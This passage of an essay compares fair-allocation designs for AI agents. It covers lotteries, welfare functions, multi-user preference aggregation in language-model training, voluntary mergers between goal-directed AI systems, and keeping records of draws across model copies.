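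Blair and Larson's lottery also guarantees that no group could do better for its members by controlling a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. Ben, for instance, is half the population, so he could put half the probability on his favourite statement, and he could object to any lottery that gave it less than a ½ chance. In a small simulation, Blair and Larson's lottery always met this standard, but choosing statements with equal probability or maximising total utility did not. When people need a single statement, Blair and Larson instead aim to make the least satisfied person as well off as possible.

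Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also average first, applying a Gini-type welfare function to expected returns. They argue that applying the function to each outcome and then averaging can't guarantee fair treatment. That is true only if fair treatment means fair prospects, because a coin toss for one place does perfectly on their measure and still leaves someone with nothing. Their method adjusts the action probabilities of a trained agent, using a second network that takes as input a running record of how much each party has received. It can therefore respond to unequal results as they build up.

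A designer might also deliberately give up independence for reasons other than fairness. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes agents with absolute prohibitions, which ignore a risk of breaking one only if it is small enough. Suppose Ronnie points a revolver with one bullet in its 100 chambers at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. If it is elsewhere, pulling the trigger only frightens her. An agent with an absolute duty not to kill shouldn't pull the trigger in either case if it knows where the bullet is. But if it doesn't know, it may treat the 1% risk of killing Amber as negligible and pull the trigger because of the lives it might save. This violates the sure-thing principle. Barrington argues that such agents aren't irrational and won't face pressure to become expected utility maximisers.

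### Training one model for many users

A company that trains one language model for millions of people has to choose a rule for combining their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled judgements already applies such a rule implicitly. Some newer methods make the rule explicit, but according to the survey, not all of them are settled practice yet.

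*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) calculates each group's expected reward, then maximises the lowest. If two groups want different answers and no compromise exists, it favours choosing between the two answers with even odds. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) also takes expectations first, but it multiplies the users' expected utilities.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) multiplies probabilities instead of utilities. Each person's score is the total probability that the policy gives to that person's favourite options. For Ana and Ben this again means even odds. But suppose a third option is worth 0.9 to each of them. It is nobody's favourite, so it adds nothing to either score. The rule still gives even odds to the other two options, and each person's expected utility is ½. Multiplying expected utilities would select the third option.

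*GTAlign* (2025) applies its welfare function to each response separately. It rewards each response according to a product-like combination of the user's welfare and the model's, and training maximises the average reward. This combination improved social welfare by 7.2% on average across tasks. Training this way favours responses that are good for both parties and gives no extra reward for alternating between extremes.

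*APPA* (2026) changes the groups' weights during training, giving more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. Once the groups are nearly equal, it returns to a plain average. Its fairness index compares groups on each question and then averages over questions, so a model can't get a good score by favouring one group on half the questions and another group on the rest.

| Method | What it combines | Where it averages |
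|---|---|---|
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | Lowest group reward | Before combining |
| *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* | Product of users' utilities | Before combining |
| *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* | Product of decision shares | Before combining |
| *GTAlign* | Product-like mix of user and model welfare | After combining |
| Park and colleagues | Concave function of each user's utility | After combining |

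Welfare functions can also guide what data developers collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses one to divide a feedback budget among different kinds of users, based on how well the existing data represents each kind.

Often the model doesn't need to compromise or use a lottery, because it can give different users different answers. If half the users want one answer and half want another, any fixed lottery between the two satisfies half of them on average, but a model that knows what each user wants can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that chat systems with accounts can see users' settings, instructions and stored memories, so they can vary their policy for each user. Giving different answers doesn't help when people want the same indivisible thing.

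### When two AI systems merge

AI systems might themselves want to build a fair agent. In the earlier example, the paperclip and staple systems each count success as 1 and failure as 0. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) points out that they can't both succeed but can both fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each. Both could therefore gain by handing their resources to a joint successor.

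Suppose the successor could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.9 or the staple goal with probability 0.88, and each system would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war.

| Arrangement | Paperclip system's chance | Staple system's chance |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successor that adds the two utilities | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin toss, then a successor for the winner | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Successor that maximises the product of expected utilities | 0.45 | 0.44 |

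A successor that adds the two utilities always makes paperclips, so the staple system would rather fight. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because one system still gets everything unless the weights exactly balance the chances of success. In that case the successor is indifferent, and nothing guarantees either system a fair chance. Tossing a trusted coin before the merger, the reply mentioned earlier, gives both systems better prospects than a war.

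The coin toss gives each system the same prospects as a product-maximising successor would, but it doesn't rely on the successor to honour an old plan. The disadvantage is that the toss settles everything at once. A paperclip maximiser that later found a way to achieve both goals would have no reason to make staples.

Dai's second example is harder to fix with a coin toss. Two systems find a locked safe and can try combinations for $1 each. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it expects to be worth 2.7. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so a guess would be worth only 1.35, less than the dollar, and it wouldn't try either. The systems could toss a coin to decide whose beliefs the merged system uses, but each thinks that if it loses the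 toss, the merged system will pay for a guess that is almost certainly wrong.

Dai concludes that standard decision theory was designed for individuals, while AI systems may need to represent groups. The coin toss weakens this conclusion for conflicts over goals.

### Who holds the coin?

A coin toss helps only if the parties trust it. In an earlier message, *trade or merge?*, Dai considers a world where AI systems keep merging with the help of a trusted third party, and asks who could play that role when only two are left. Cryptography can partly fill it. Each system secretly picks 0 or 1 and publishes a coded fingerprint of its choice, so it can't change the number later. Both then reveal their numbers. One system wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. The result is fair if at least one of them chose at random. But whichever system reveals last can see that it has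 lost and back out, so both have to hand over control of their resources first.

Inspectors will find it hard to tell from one result whether a draw was fair, because a fair coin and a biased one can both land heads. Even 100 tosses may not reveal a bias, since a fair coin usually gives between 40 and 60 heads, and so does a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Inspectors can learn more by checking the procedure, including whether someone recorded before the toss who gets heads, and whether the random number came from a source the agent doesn't control.

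Even if developers train a language model to choose by lottery, operators can remove the lottery by setting the model to always choose its most probable next token. If the model gives Ana's name a probability of 50.1% and Ben's 49.9%, Ana then wins every time.

Copies of a model make it easy to get another draw. Suppose Ben loses a toss, opens a new conversation with the same model, and asks it to allocate the place. If the new copy doesn't know about the first toss, it tosses again. Ben can stop as soon as he wins, so three restarts raise his chance of winning from 50% to about 94%, even though each copy behaved fairly given what it knew. To prevent this, the record of the draw has to be kept with the place, and every copy has to check it before acting.

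Copies that handle different cases also need to share information. As with the two courses, separate fair draws can waste opportunities that a joint plan would use. If all the copies use the same random number, everyone listed first might win together. An agent that cares only about prospects would be indifferent to this, but one that cares about results across the whole group might not be.

The same applies when developers replace a model. A successor that is given only the welfare function will repeat draws that its predecessor has already made. It also needs the plan, the results so far and the chances people had in the branches that didn't occur. The designer must decide how far back this record goes, which is the starting-point problem again. If nobody can maintain such a record, it may be safer to use a weighted sum with a single public draw for each tie, because the successor then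 needs only a record of who won.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it optimises | What it does in Diamond's case | Will it pay for a fair draw? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises unequal results | The expected value of a concave function of people's results | Is indifferent between the toss and giving Ana the place | No | Ex ante Pareto |
| Adds utilities and draws lots on ties | A weighted sum of expected utilities | Tosses the coin because the options tie | No | Aversion to inequality in utilities, and the draw itself if one option is slightly better |
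| Records past allocations | Expected welfare, counting what people have already received | Is indifferent if nobody has received anything yet | No | Ex ante Pareto, and either a small state or a full memory |
| Records how it chose people | Expected utility over results and procedures | Tosses the coin | Yes, up to the value the designer puts on a fair procedure | Outcomes that list only who gets what |
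| Keeps to one plan | A concave function of expected utilities under the whole policy | Tosses the coin | Yes, by an amount that depends on the function | Independence, state-by-state dominance and decision-tree separability |
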